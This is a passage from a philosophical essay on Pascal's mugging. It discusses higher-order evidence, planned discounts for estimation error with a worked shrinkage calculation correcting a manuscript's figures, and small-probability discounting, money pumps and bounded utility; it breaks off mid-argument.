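Philosophers call information of this kind higher-order evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2022) defines it as evidence about a believer's rational capacities, performance or evidential situation. Ye's *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* gives the example of a detective who has rationally concluded that John is the murderer and then remembers that she hasn't slept for days. Her lack of sleep bears on whether she has read the evidence correctly, not on whether John did it. Pascal's poor record with muggers is also evidence about him rather than about the man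 in front of him.

Arnauld has two replies. First, adopting *q* means giving up the principle that Pascal should update on all his evidence. He has seen the mugger's face, and what he saw supports either 10⁻¹⁶ or 10⁻²⁰, even if he can't work out which. Second, the correction is another calculation that Pascal may get wrong. Suppose the right corrected figure is 10⁻¹⁹, but in the alley he is equally likely to arrive at 10⁻¹⁸ or 10⁻²⁰. If the mugger again offers an apparent 50% profit, the offer is actually worth 0.15 times what Pascal would hand over in the first case and 15 times in the second. As before, Pascal should plan to refuse after the higher figure and pay after the lower one.

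Pascal insists that he could make the correction in the two-type model, since he only has to leave his probability unchanged. Arnauld agrees, but attributes this to the model's simplicity. A real person has some ability to judge whether a stranger is trustworthy, so he ought to let the stranger's appearance affect his probability somewhat, and he can easily misjudge how much.

Arnauld's second reply is the stronger one, although it also applies to plans. Pascal could try to correct his correction, and then correct that, but he could make another mistake at each step. With a plan, he can do the difficult reasoning at home, where he has time to check it. In the alley, he only has to notice what estimate he has reached and look up what to do. But he still has to know how often he makes each kind of mistake, and he can be wrong about that at home too. Planning helps when he understands his general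 record better than he can judge a particular mugger.

### Plans for people who make mistakes

Schoenfield (2018), in *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, develops the same distinction for beliefs. Her example is Aisha, a pilot working out whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her instruments support a probability of 0.99 that she does, and she correctly concludes that she has enough. She then learns that at her altitude she may have hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning, and that pilots in her position get such calculations right only half the time. Calibrationists say her confidence should fall to 0.5. Their opponents, whom Schoenfield calls steadfasters, say it should stay at 0.99, because the altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank.

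Schoenfield shows that both sides have a point, because following a rule successfully differs from planning to follow it. A common measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, squares the distance between a person's confidence in a claim and the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better:

| What Aisha does | Expected inaccuracy |
|---|---|
| Succeeds in having the confidence her instruments support | 0.01 |
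| Plans to have it, but reasons correctly only half the time | 0.49 |
| Plans to have a confidence of 0.5 | 0.25 |

The steadfast rule would serve Aisha best if she could be sure of following it, but if she only plans to follow it, she will be 99% confident of the wrong answer half the time. Schoenfield compares this to planning a holiday on the moon, which would be more exciting than camping but will probably end with the planner unhappy at home. She proves that calibration is the better plan on every "strictly proper" measure of accuracy, meaning any measure by which people always expect their own probabilities to be the most accurate. If Aisha's probability of reasoning correctly were some other number *r*, she should plan to have a confidence of *r* in whatever answer she reached.

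Schoenfield doesn't reject the steadfast rule just because it is hard to follow. Wishful thinkers may be unable to avoid their beliefs, but those beliefs are still irrational. A demanding rule is a bad plan only if trying to follow it predictably leads to worse results than aiming at something else. She also sets aside impairments that would stop Aisha from calibrating, which are the errors Arnauld worries about.

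Isaacs and Russell (2022), in *Updating Without Evidence*, extend this approach to any rule a person might try to follow, including rules that nobody could follow reliably. They judge each rule by the beliefs a person would actually end up with after adopting it. In one of their cases, a woman is waiting in a café for an old friend, and the next person through the door is equally likely to be the friend or a similar-looking stranger. She always recognizes the friend, but she mistakes the stranger for the friend half the time.

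She will therefore guess "friend" correctly half the time, guess "friend" wrongly a quarter of the time, and guess "stranger" correctly the remaining quarter. Two-thirds of her "friend" guesses are right, so the best plan is to be two-thirds confident after guessing "friend" and certain after guessing "stranger". The plan makes her less confident when the friend walks in, even though her evidence seems much stronger in that case. As with Pascal's muggers, the best response to an impression depends on what else could have caused it, and can be the opposite of what the impression suggests.

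The best plan also depends on the form of one's errors. Isaacs and Russell describe a woman whose brother hopes to get into a music school. If she aims for a confidence of 0.8 or more that he will get in, she ends up certain that he will. If she aims for 0.2 or less, she ends up certain that he won't, and if she aims for anything in between, she ends up at 0.5. Suppose he wins a competition that raises his chances to 90%. She can't be 90% confident, so she must choose between certainty and 0.5. Certainty is better under the Brier score, with an expected inaccuracy of 0.1 against 0.25. But 0.5 is better under a logarithmic measure, because the penalty for being certain of a falsehood is infinite. Pascal doesn't have to choose between these measures, because he judges his plans by expected utility. But he has to allow for errors about utility itself, as Arnauld reminds him at the end of the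 dialogue.

Gallow (2018), in *Updating for Externalists*, considers people who can't be sure what their evidence is, such as someone glancing at a distant, unmarked clock. He argues that conditionalization can mislead them and offers another rule that he says has the highest expected accuracy of those available to them. In the published version, as Isaacs and Russell describe it, a person's way of learning can "misfire", so that she responds correctly to evidence she doesn't have. Pascal makes this mistake if he takes a Low mugger for a High one and then calculates perfectly.

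Gallow uses an example from Bernhard Salow to show how badly conditionalization, the ordinary rule for updating, can go wrong. A woman who is one-third confident that she is popular asks a friend who knows the truth to hide a ball under one of three cups. The friend hides it under the second cup if she is popular and under one of the other two if she isn't, then lifts an empty cup other than the second. If the woman learns only that the ball isn't under the lifted cup, conditionalization raises her confidence that she is popular to one-half, whichever cup it was. Repeating the game raises it to two-thirds, then four-fifths, then eight-ninths. Gallow concludes that people shouldn't plan to update in a way they expect will make them more confident whatever the truth is. By that standard, if Pascal expects tomorrow's estimates to be higher on average than the probability he assigns today, he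 shouldn't plan to take them at face value.

Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) asks when people should defer to the judgement of others, including their own future selves. Gallow draws from Elga's work the view that a person who knows something an adviser doesn't should ask what the adviser would think after learning it. Tomorrow, Pascal will have seen the mugger but may have forgotten how poor his own judgement is. He should therefore defer today to what his future self would conclude if reminded of this. In the two-type model, his future self would conclude that he can learn nothing from the mugger's looks.

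### Keeping to the plan

When Pascal first agrees to make a plan, he resolves to stick to it even if he later changes his mind. At that stage he still thinks he will update perfectly, so he gives up nothing by promising. Once he admits that he makes mistakes, the promise becomes essential. After a High estimate, an offer at a 50% profit looks worth 1.5 units to him, but his plan is to refuse it. If he reconsiders and trusts his estimate, he will hand over his wallet.

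Reconsidering can also make Pascal refuse when he should pay. Suppose a mugger promises 10¹⁸ days and Pascal's estimate is Low. The offer seems to be worth 0.01, but after allowing for his errors it is worth about 50. If he trusts the estimate, he keeps his wallet and misses what is, under the model, an excellent bargain.

Reconsidering does no harm if he remembers how unreliable he is and corrects for it properly, because he then makes the decision he had planned. Binding himself to the plan matters only when he would make the correction badly or forget it. The commitment stops him from overruling a more careful judgement with one he has reason to distrust, but it gives him no new information about the mugger.

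Schoenfield explains why such a commitment is hard to justify to the person who has to keep it. After people change their minds, they rate their new probabilities as the most accurate, so they can always ask why their earlier opinions should still matter, a question she doesn't try to answer. Pascal is in the same position in the alley, since each unit he gives up by refusing looks like a real loss to him. Arnauld could point out that the earlier Pascal knew about his errors, but this will persuade Pascal only if he still believes he is making one.

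A more practical solution is for Pascal to let someone else control the payment. He could leave his wallet with Arnauld, report his probability estimate and the promised payoff, and have Arnauld pay only when the plan requires it. A foundation could similarly fix its discount for speculative projects before any proposals arrive and require a second committee to approve exceptions.

If Pascal can't arrange anything of this kind, he should judge the plan by what will happen if he adopts it, as Isaacs and Russell judge rules for belief. A resolution that he will break in the alley is no better than having no plan. Leaving his wallet at home would stop him paying, but it would also stop him accepting the good offers. In the two-type model, where every offer looks 50% profitable, paying every mugger gains about 3,750 units per encounter on average. Refusing only after High estimates adds an eighth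 of a unit to that, whereas refusing everyone gives up the whole amount. Pascal may well doubt a model that makes paying muggers so rewarding, but if he accepts its probabilities and his unlimited utilities, refusing everyone is much worse than having no plan.

Committing to a plan can also do harm if the plan rests on a mistaken view of his abilities. Suppose Pascal believes that he can't tell the two types apart, but he gets them right nine times in ten. An offer at a 50% profit after a High estimate is then worth about 1.35, but his plan makes him turn it down every time. Anyone making a binding plan should therefore specify what evidence would justify revising it, such as a long record of their estimates checked against the truth. Pascal could build such a record for everyday judgements about who keeps small promises, but not for promises with a probability near 10⁻¹⁶, because he will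 almost certainly never see one of them kept.

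## How large the planned discount should be

In the two-type model, Pascal should divide a High estimate by only about two, so he should still plan to pay Bostrom's mugger. Arnauld therefore proposes a second model, in which the evidential probability and Pascal's errors both range over many orders of magnitude. According to Russell, Pascal should then divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225. That figure doesn't follow from the model's stated assumptions, which imply he should more than double the estimate.

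### Errors that balance in log odds

Before Pascal meets the next mugger, his prior for the log odds that the evidence will support is a normal distribution with a mean of −16 and a standard deviation of 2. He is therefore about 95% confident that the evidential probability will lie between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹². The error in his estimate of the log odds is also normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. His probability estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, and about a third of the time it is off by a factor of more than 1,000.

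Pascal says these sound like unbiased estimates. Arnauld agrees that they are unbiased in log odds, but says they overstate probabilities on average, because going up an order of magnitude adds more than going down one subtracts. For example, the average of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, nearly four times the middle value.

Pascal's errors are so large that if the evidence supports a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, his estimates will average about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, more than a billion times too high, even though half of them will be too low. A few extremely high estimates account for nearly all of that average.

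Arnauld concludes that people should generally scale down the expected utility of long shots. He is right that, for any given evidential probability, the estimates are too high on average. But Pascal, like the donor choosing a project, sees only the estimate, so he needs the average evidential probability across cases with similar estimates.

### The corrected probability

Let *p* be Pascal's estimate and *x* its logarithm to base 10, which can stand in for its log odds here. The shrinkage formula for normal distributions gives the posterior mean of the true log odds:

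−16 + (4/13) × (*x* + 16)

The weight on the estimate, *w*, is 4/13 because the prior variance is 2² = 4 and the error variance is 3² = 9. The variance remaining after the estimate is 4 × 9/13 = 36/13, or about 2.77.

As with the lognormal prior for charities, converting the posterior mean straight back would give the median probability, not the higher average that Pascal needs. If a quantity *L* is normal with mean *μ* and variance *v*, then writing 10^*L* as *e*^(*L* ln 10) and completing the square shows that

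average of 10^*L* = 10^(*μ* + 1.151*v*)

where 1.151 is half the natural logarithm of 10. The corrected probability *q* therefore satisfies

log₁₀ *q* = −16 + (4/13) × (*x* + 16) + 1.151 × 36/13

Since 36/13 equals 9/13 × 4, the terms that don't involve *x* can be grouped:

log₁₀ *q* = (4/13) × *x* + (9/13) × (−16 + 1.151 × 4)

The last bracket is about −11.4, which is the logarithm of the prior mean probability, *m*. So *m* is about 4 × 10⁻¹², far above the prior median of 10⁻¹⁶, and the correction becomes

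*q* = *p*^*w* × *m*^(1−*w*)

*q* is a weighted geometric average of the estimate *p* and the prior mean. If *p* is 10⁻¹², the base-10 logarithm of *q* is −3.69 − 7.89 = −11.58, so *q* is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹².

A direct sum confirms this without using the formula. Suppose the true log odds can only be even numbers. Multiplying the prior density at each value by the density of the error that would produce an estimate of 10⁻¹², and scaling the results to add up to 1, gives the following:

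| True log odds | Probability after an estimate of 10⁻¹² | Contribution to the average, in trillionths |
|---|---|---|
| −18 or lower | 7.6% | 0.00 |
| −16 | 36% | 0.00 |
| −14 | 43% | 0.00 |
| −12 | 12% | 0.12 |
| −10 | 1 in 130 | 0.79 |
| −8 | 1 in 8,200 | 1.22 |
| −6 | 1 in 2.2 million | 0.45 |
| −4 or higher | 1 in 2.6 billion | 0.04 |
| **Total** | | **2.62** |

### The published figures

The manuscript gives scale factors for three estimates, and none of them matches the formula:

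| Pascal's estimate | Manuscript | Formula with a prior centre of −16 | Formula with a prior centre of −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | divide by about 5,000 | divide by 9 | divide by 5,400 |
| 10⁻¹² | divide by 225 | multiply by 2.6 | divide by 224 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | multiply by about 1,500 | multiply by 900,000 | multiply by 1,500 |

The manuscript's results are all too low by roughly the same factor, about 590. The weight on the estimate is correct, and only the constant is wrong. A prior with a mean of −20 instead of −16 would reproduce all three figures to within rounding. A mistake in converting between log odds and probabilities could have the same effect. The cause is unclear because Russell didn't publish the code with the manuscript, and the footnote that should link to it reads "TODO".

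The difference reverses the advice in the dialogue. Arnauld tells Pascal that if he estimates the probability at 10⁻¹², he should refuse a mugger who offers a hundredfold return but accept one who offers a thousandfold return. On the stated assumptions, Pascal should accept even an offer that seems worth only 0.4 times the wallet. Bostrom's original offer, which seemed worth 100 units at an estimate of 10⁻¹⁶, would be worth about 150,000.

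As in Russell's general pattern, Pascal should still scale down unusually high estimates and scale up unusually low ones, so he does best to pay the muggers he trusts least. Under the formula, he should hand over his wallet at an estimate of 10⁻²⁰, even though the offer then seems to be worth about a millionth of the wallet. A mugger who knew this could try to look as dishonest as possible, but Pascal's error model no longer describes muggers who choose their appearance to exploit the plan.

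### Why Pascal should raise an estimate that is probably too high

If Pascal estimates a probability of 10⁻¹², the median evidential probability is about 10⁻¹⁴·⁸, and there is a 95% chance that his estimate is too high. He should still multiply it by 2.6, because in the other 5% of cases it is too low, sometimes by a factor of 10,000 or more, and those cases account for most of the average. In the direct sum, about two-thirds of the total comes from log odds of −8 or above, which together have a probability of about 1 in 8,000.

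Arnauld noticed that a wide spread of errors raises the average estimate above the true evidential probability. But a wide prior also raises the average evidential probability far above the typical one. When Pascal averages over the evidential probabilities that could have led to his estimate, the width of the prior can outweigh his tendency to overestimate.

Psychologists have also found that the apparent bias in people's probability judgements depends on whether the judgements are grouped by the true probability or by the estimate. Studies that grouped them by objective probability found underconfidence, while studies that grouped them by stated probability and compared it with how often people were right found overconfidence. Erev and colleagues (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and obtained both results from the same data. They also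 reproduced both with a model in which random error disturbs otherwise accurate judgements. A finding that people overestimate small probabilities therefore doesn't settle what to do with a particular small estimate.

The corrected figure lies outside the range between Pascal's estimate of 10⁻¹² and the typical value of 10⁻¹⁶, which may also seem odd. A posterior mean usually lies between the estimate and the prior mean. *Imprecision Attenuates Updating* (2025) notes that this rule relies on symmetrical distributions, and Chambers and Healy showed in 2012 that it can easily fail without them. Pascal's distributions are symmetrical in log odds but very lopsided as probabilities. In his model the corrected figure does lie between the estimate and the prior *mean*, which is 40,000 times the median.

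Under the formula, Pascal should lower *p* if it is above *m* and raise it if it is below. On the stated assumptions, only about one estimate in ten is above *m*, but those few are so much too high that they raise the average of all his estimates far above the average true probability, even though he should raise the rest.

### How the answer changes with the inputs

Pascal has little evidence about how widely the probabilities of muggers' honesty vary, yet the answer depends heavily on it. The next table keeps the median at 10⁻¹⁶ and the standard deviation of the error at 3, and changes only the width of the prior:

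| Prior standard deviation | Approximate 95% range of evidential probabilities | Estimate that needs no correction | What to do with an estimate of 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10⁻¹⁷ to 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁵·⁷ | divide by 4,100 |
| 1.0 | 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁴·⁸ | divide by 370 |
| 1.5 | 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹³·⁴ | divide by 13 |
| 2.0 | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹¹·⁴ | multiply by 2.6 |
| 2.5 | 10⁻²¹ to 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁸·⁸ | multiply by 77 |

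The correction changes direction when the prior's standard deviation reaches about 1.86. Nobody could tell by introspection whether their prior had a standard deviation of 1.8 or 1.9, especially for something as unfamiliar as the honesty of magicians.

The tail of the prior matters as much as its width. Suppose Pascal keeps the standard deviation of 2 but becomes certain that no mugger's appearance could support a probability above 10⁻¹⁰, when before he was 99.9% sure. The scale factor for an estimate of 10⁻¹² then falls from 2.6 to about 0.44, so he should more than halve the estimate instead of raising it. Russell chose normal distributions because they are a natural way to represent random errors on an unlimited scale. That is a reasonable starting point, but it isn't evidence about the top 0.1% of the prior, which determines here whether Pascal should raise or lower his estimate.

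The size of Pascal's errors has less influence. Arnauld says more widely spread errors make the discount larger. This is true for estimates above *m*, but for estimates below *m*, larger errors make the increase larger. Even if Pascal's judgement were worthless, he would only replace *p* with *m*, so no amount of random error can justify dividing an estimate by more than *p*/*m*. With a prior standard deviation of 1, that limit is about 700 for an estimate of 10⁻¹². With a standard deviation of 2, there is no discount, and the increase can't exceed a factor of four.

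A systematic tendency to overestimate also has a limited effect on the corrected probability. If Pascal's log odds are typically 3 too high, he should divide his estimate by 1,000 before applying the formula. This lowers the corrected probability by a factor of only about 8, because the estimate has a weight of 4/13. The total correction then divides an estimate of 10⁻¹² by about 3.

### Starting from the probability Pascal has now

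Pascal can reduce his dependence on the width of the prior by choosing its mean instead of its median. The mean *m* is his present probability that the next mugger will be honest. If he expected his evidence to support a higher probability on average, he should raise his present probability now. There is a tension in the example because someone whose prior is centred on 10⁻¹⁶ with a standard deviation of 2 must already, at least implicitly, give the next mugger a 4 × 10⁻¹² chance of being honest.

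Suppose Pascal instead decides that his present probability is 10⁻¹⁶. With a prior standard deviation of 2, the median must be about 10⁻²⁰·⁶. He should leave an estimate of 10⁻¹⁶ unchanged and divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by about 590. With a standard deviation of 1, he should divide the 10⁻¹² estimate by about 4,000. The standard deviation still affects the size of the correction, but no longer its direction.

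This approach moves the difficulty to choosing *m*. If only one mugger in 1,000 looked honest enough to support a probability of 10⁻¹², Pascal's present probability would have to be at least 10⁻¹⁵, however dishonest the other 999 looked. He therefore has to consider the most convincing mugger he might meet rather than the typical one, but he can do this at home, where Arnauld can question his answer.

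### Estimates that people have already corrected

The formula assumes that Pascal reports his raw impression. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) uses the same mathematics to describe how people judge quantities, but in its model people shrink their impressions before they answer.

The model treats a person's impression of a briefly seen cloud of dots as the logarithm of the number of dots plus a normal error, whose spread is the same for any number. If people combine this impression with a lognormal prior and report the posterior mean, their average answer is proportional to the true number raised to the power *w*, with *w* defined as before. They should overestimate small numbers of dots and underestimate large ones, as experiments since 1949 have found. Distraction should make the impression noisier and the shrinkage stronger, which Anobile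 and colleagues found in 2012 when they gave people another visual task at the same time.

Khaw and colleagues then tested the model with money by asking 20 Columbia University students to choose repeatedly between a sure sum, from $5.55 to $31.40, and a 58% chance of a larger one. How often the students took the gamble depended mainly on the ratio between the two sums, as it should if people judge amounts on a logarithmic scale, although choices involving the largest sure sum fitted this pattern less well. The experiment kept the probability fixed, so it supports Russell's choice of scale only by analogy and does not measure the spread of errors in estimating probabilities near 10⁻¹⁶.

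If Pascal's intuition works in the same way, he may not need the planned correction. Suppose his present probability is 10⁻¹⁶, the prior standard deviation is 2, and a mugger's offer gives him a raw impression of 10⁻¹². His intuition may already lower this to 10⁻¹⁴·⁸ before he puts a number on it. If he then corrects that number as though it were a raw impression, he will needlessly divide it by a further 7. Kaas warned donors against the same double correction. Pascal would still tend to overestimate the smallest probabilities, just as people overestimate small clouds of dots, but his reported figures would be right on average for anyone who had to act on them.

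### Why a larger promise defeats the discount

Even with the right prior and error model, the discount can't make Pascal safe from an adaptive mugger. Let *c* be the value of his wallet and *u* the promised reward. Suppose his plan multiplies the apparent expected utility by a scale factor *k*, which may depend on his estimate *p* but not on *u*. He pays whenever

*k* × *p* × *u* > *c*

If *k* and *p* are both above zero, then *c*/(*k* × *p*) is finite, and Pascal will hand over his wallet for any promise larger than that. This is true however he chose *k*. For example, with a prior median of 10⁻¹⁶ and a standard deviation of 1, he divides an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 370, so the mugger has to promise more than 3.7 × 10¹⁴ happy days instead of 10¹². The mugger doesn't need to know the discount, because he can keep doubling his offer until Pascal accepts. Averaging over several possible values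 of *k* doesn't help Pascal, since the average is still above zero if any of them is.

Russell concedes the point. Arnauld tells Pascal that the discount "will always be finite", so some extreme offers will remain worth accepting.

A scale factor that falls as the promise grows can do better, but only if it falls fast enough. If Pascal divided every offer by the square root of the promised number of days, an estimate of 10⁻¹² would still lead him to pay for any promise above 10²⁴ days. To refuse every promise, he needs *k* × *u* to stay at or below *c*/*p*, so *k* must eventually fall at least in proportion to 1/*u*. The leverage penalty falls at exactly this rate, and Karnofsky's correction falls faster. Russell's model can't produce such a scale factor, because Pascal estimates a single probability that the mugger will keep any promise, whatever its size. A scale factor that doesn't depend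 on the size of the promise would have to be zero to make him refuse every promise.

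## Treating very small probabilities as zero

Russell's discount can't stop an adaptive mugger because it never reaches zero. With a cut-off, Pascal instead chooses a threshold and treats any probability below it as zero when he makes decisions. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in the eighteenth century for the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2ⁿ if that takes *n* tosses. Each possible value of *n* adds 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ = $1 to the expected winnings, so they are infinite, yet Bernoulli thought nobody sensible would pay even 20 coins to play. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) examines modern versions of his proposal, known as small-probability discounting, and finds serious faults in all of them.

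A cut-off applies even when Pascal already knows the evidential probability. Shrinkage and planned discounts would then have nothing to correct, because they are meant to bring his estimate closer to an offer's true expected utility. Suppose a ticket wins if a machine that anyone may inspect draws one particular ball out of ten billion. Someone with a threshold of one in a billion gives the ticket no weight, whether the prize is a bicycle or a cure for every disease.

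Pascal can treat a very small probability as zero when making a decision without believing that it is zero. If he gave the mugger's story a probability of zero, conditionalization could never raise it, even after a visit to the Seventh Dimension. With a cut-off, he still believes that the probability is 10⁻¹⁶, and he starts to take the offer seriously once evidence lifts it above the threshold. He can therefore respond to dramatic evidence, such as the sky opening, while someone who applies a very steep leverage penalty can't.

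According to Kosonen, the philosopher Bradley Monton (2019) argues that people ought to ignore very small probabilities, while Nicholas J. J. Smith (2014) argues only that they are permitted to. Smith lets the threshold for ignoring a probability vary from one decision to another, and when an option has finitely many possible outcomes, the threshold may be lower than the probability of any of them. Bostrom's mugger either keeps his promise or doesn't, so Smith's version does not necessarily protect Pascal from him.

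### Outcomes, states and tails

In the simplest version, the person discards every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and maximizes expected utility. The result then depends on how finely he divides the outcomes. Suppose a dam has a thousand sections, at most one of which can fail this year, and each has a 10⁻⁷ probability of failing. With a threshold of 10⁻⁶, a council that lists each section's failure as a separate outcome discards all of them. If it instead lists "the dam fails" as a single outcome, that outcome has a probability of 10⁻⁴, so the council takes it into account.

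Much larger risks can be treated as zero in the same way. Kosonen cites Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. If that risk is spread evenly over the century, it is about 1 in 26 million per hour.

One remedy is to treat two outcomes as different only if the person prefers one to the other. The council can then combine the breaches if they would all kill the same number of people. But if the death tolls run from 500,001 to 501,000, the council prefers some breaches to others, so it has to treat them separately and ignore them all.

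The simplest version also makes a free ticket with a tiny chance of a prize no better than having no ticket. An obvious repair is to use the discarded outcomes as tie-breakers, but Kosonen gives an example where this doesn't help. The threshold is 3%, and a machine draws a whole number from 1 to 100:

| Number drawn | Option A pays | Option B pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 49 | $10 | $10 |
| 50 | $10 | $100 |
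| 51 | $100 | $100 |
| 52 to 100 | nothing | nothing |

Option B pays $90 more than A if the number is 50, and at least as much as A for every other number. But the chance of $100 is 1% under A and 2% under B, so the person ignores that prize in both. A then pays $10 on 50 of the remaining 99 numbers and is worth $5.05, while B pays $10 on 49 of the remaining 98 and is worth $5. The person chooses A, and the tie-breaker doesn't apply because the two values differ.

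Applying the threshold to states of the world avoids this mistake. The person ignores the numbers 50 and 51 under both options, finds a tie, and lets the tie-breaker favour B. But which numbers belong to the same state depends on the options under comparison. Suppose the threshold is now 2%, and the options are:

- A pays $1,000 for the numbers 1 and 2, and otherwise nothing.
- B always pays $10.
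- C pays $1,000 for the number 1, and otherwise $1.

When the person compares A with B, the numbers 1 and 2 form one state with a probability of 2%, which she doesn't ignore, so she values A at $20 and prefers it to B's $10. When she compares B with C, the number 1 is its own state with a probability of 1%, so she ignores it and prefers B's $10 to C's $1. When she compares C with A, the numbers 1 and 2 are separate states because C pays differently for each, so she ignores both and prefers C's $1 to nothing. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If she instead defines the states using all three options together, she chooses B, but switches to A if C is no longer available.

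Tail discounting avoids all of these problems. The person orders the outcomes from worst to best and ignores those at each end, up to a threshold probability. The thousand breaches are now together at the bad end, so the council ignores only the ten worst and counts the other 990. Stochastic discounting is similar, but the person keeps the extreme outcomes and lowers their value. He treats a rare jackpot as only as good as the best result he has a non-negligible chance of matching or beating.

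Both versions can fail if Pascal applies them to his total happiness instead of the happiness the mugger would add. If he thinks he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going to heaven anyway, a thousand quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days is no longer an extreme outcome, and he pays the mugger. To prevent this, he has to measure gains and losses relative to what would happen if he refused.

### A money pump

Tail and stochastic discounting both violate independence, one of the axioms of expected utility theory. Independence requires that if X is better than Y, a gamble that gives X with some probability, and otherwise Z, is better than the same gamble with Y in place of X. A cut-off violates this because adding an earlier stage to a gamble can reduce the probability of a serious harm below the threshold.

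Kosonen shows how someone could exploit this with a money pump, a series of offers that leads a person to pay for something he could have kept for free. Suppose Pascal uses stochastic discounting with a threshold of 2%, and values money at its face value. He holds a ticket that pays $1 with a probability of 98%. Otherwise it leads to a fair coin toss, which wins him $1 on heads and costs him $1 million on tails. A broker tells him in advance what is going to happen:

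1. Before the draw, Pascal can pay half a cent to keep the ticket exactly as it is.
2. If he doesn't pay, and the draw leads to the coin toss, the broker will offer to cancel the toss free of charge.
3. Pascal knows he would accept, because a 50% chance of losing $1 million is far above his threshold. Not paying therefore gives him a 98% chance of $1 and otherwise nothing, which he values at 98 cents.
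4. Paying gives him a 99% chance of $1 and a 1% chance of losing $1 million. He ignores the 1%, so he values this at 99 cents, less about half a cent for the fee.

Pascal pays, even though he could have kept the same ticket for nothing by declining both offers. An ordinary expected utility maximizer would value the ticket at about minus $9,999, so it would refuse to pay and gladly let the broker cancel the toss.

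A lower threshold doesn't prevent this. If the threshold and the probability that the draw leads to the toss are both one in a million, and the ticket's prize is $1 million, Pascal will pay up to 50 cents to stay exposed to a loss that can be as large as the broker likes.

If Pascal plans to decline both offers and sticks to the plan, he avoids the fee. But when the draw leads to the toss, he has to accept an even chance of losing $1 million that he could cancel for free. Kosonen argues that no reasonable theory can recommend this, especially as the example also works when the toss is almost certain to end in the loss. Arnauld's plans protected Pascal from misjudging a stranger in the alley, but here he knows every probability exactly and his plan rules out the sensible choice.

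Pascal could instead adopt a rule against paying for anything he could keep for free. He would then decline the fee and cancel the toss, as the expected utility maximizer does. However, the broker can avoid the rule by changing the paid ticket's odds very slightly, so that it is no longer the ticket Pascal could have kept.

A cut-off also makes people care a lot about tiny changes in probability near the threshold. With a threshold of one in a million, a one-in-a-million chance of $1 billion is worth $1,000, but a chance of 0.9999999 in a million is worth nothing. So Pascal would pay almost $1,000 to raise his chance of winning by one in ten trillion. Kosonen finds this less worrying than the broker's scheme, because Pascal at least gets something for his money. A vague threshold might reduce the effect.

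People who maximize expected utility with no upper limit on utility can be money-pumped too. Suppose one of them has a ticket for a St. Petersburg game that pays in days of life. Any result will be finite, so once she knows hers, she would give up 100 days to exchange it for a new ticket. She foresees that this would leave her with the same kind of ticket and 100 fewer days, so she gives up 50 days now to prevent the exchange. She could have kept her first ticket without losing any days by declining both offers. This trap requires a game with infinitely many possible results, whereas Pascal's requires only a draw and a coin.

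### Recklessness, timidity and a limit on utility

Beckstead and Thomas call someone who accepts all of the devil's swaps reckless, and other writers call this view fanaticism. Someone who refuses a swap, however large the reward, is timid. The only other option is to reject transitivity, the principle that a chain of improvements must end in something better than its start.

Anyone who uses a cut-off and keeps transitivity is timid, but only at the threshold. With a threshold of one in a million, he accepts the first 13,808 of the devil's swaps and refuses the next. He then has about a one-in-a-million chance of living for 10¹³⁸⁰⁸ years and will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas object that no threshold rules out all the objectionable gambles and nothing else. If utility has no upper limit, someone with a cut-off still prefers a large enough prize at a probability just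 above the threshold to any sure good.

Another way to be timid is to put an upper limit on utility. If no outcome is worth more than *B*, a probability *p* can add at most *p* × *B* to an offer's value. With a limit of 10¹⁰ units, the 10⁻¹⁶ probability in the mugger's offer adds at most a millionth of a unit, so Pascal keeps his wallet whatever the mugger promises. Unlike a probability cut-off, a limit on utility is consistent with expected utility theory, so the broker's scheme doesn't work.

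Theorists disagree about whether utility must have a limit. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson cite defenders of both views. They note that the continuity axiom of expected utility theory rules out infinite utilities but allows finite utilities to increase without limit. Utility must have a limit if the theory also covers gambles with infinitely many outcomes, because otherwise the St. Petersburg game can have infinite value.

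The main drawback of a limit on utility is that, for large numbers of people, utility no longer grows in proportion to the number. Suppose the utility of *n* happy lives is *n*/(*n* + 10¹⁰), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Saving a trillion lives for certain has a utility of 0.9901. A 99% chance of saving any number of lives is worth less than 0.99, so saving a trillion for certain is better than a 99% chance of saving a trillion trillion.

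Kosonen describes further problems, several of them from Beckstead and Thomas. Extra happy lives add almost nothing near utility's upper limit, so a 50% chance of many more of them may not make up for a 50% chance of one more headache. If utility also has a lower limit, a 50% chance of one more lollipop can outweigh a 50% chance of a vast number of extra miserable lives.

The right choice can also depend on ancient history. Suppose there is a 90% chance that history has already contained the equivalent of 10 trillion happy lives, and a 10% chance that it has contained only a billion. One project would add a trillion lives in the first case, and another would add 100 million in the second. Under the same formula, the second project is about ten times better, although it is much less likely to succeed and would add far fewer lives.

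### Arguments for fanaticism

Hayden Wilkinson (2022) thinks these drawbacks are serious enough to make fanaticism the better view. One of his arguments, which Kosonen presents in Russell's version, relies on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one.

Suppose a safe option creates one happy life for certain, and a risky one creates 11 with a probability of 10% and otherwise none. On a distant planet that nobody here can affect, there will be no happy lives if the risky option would succeed. If it would fail, there will be between 1 and 10, and each number has an overall probability of 9%. The total for both places is then distributed as follows:

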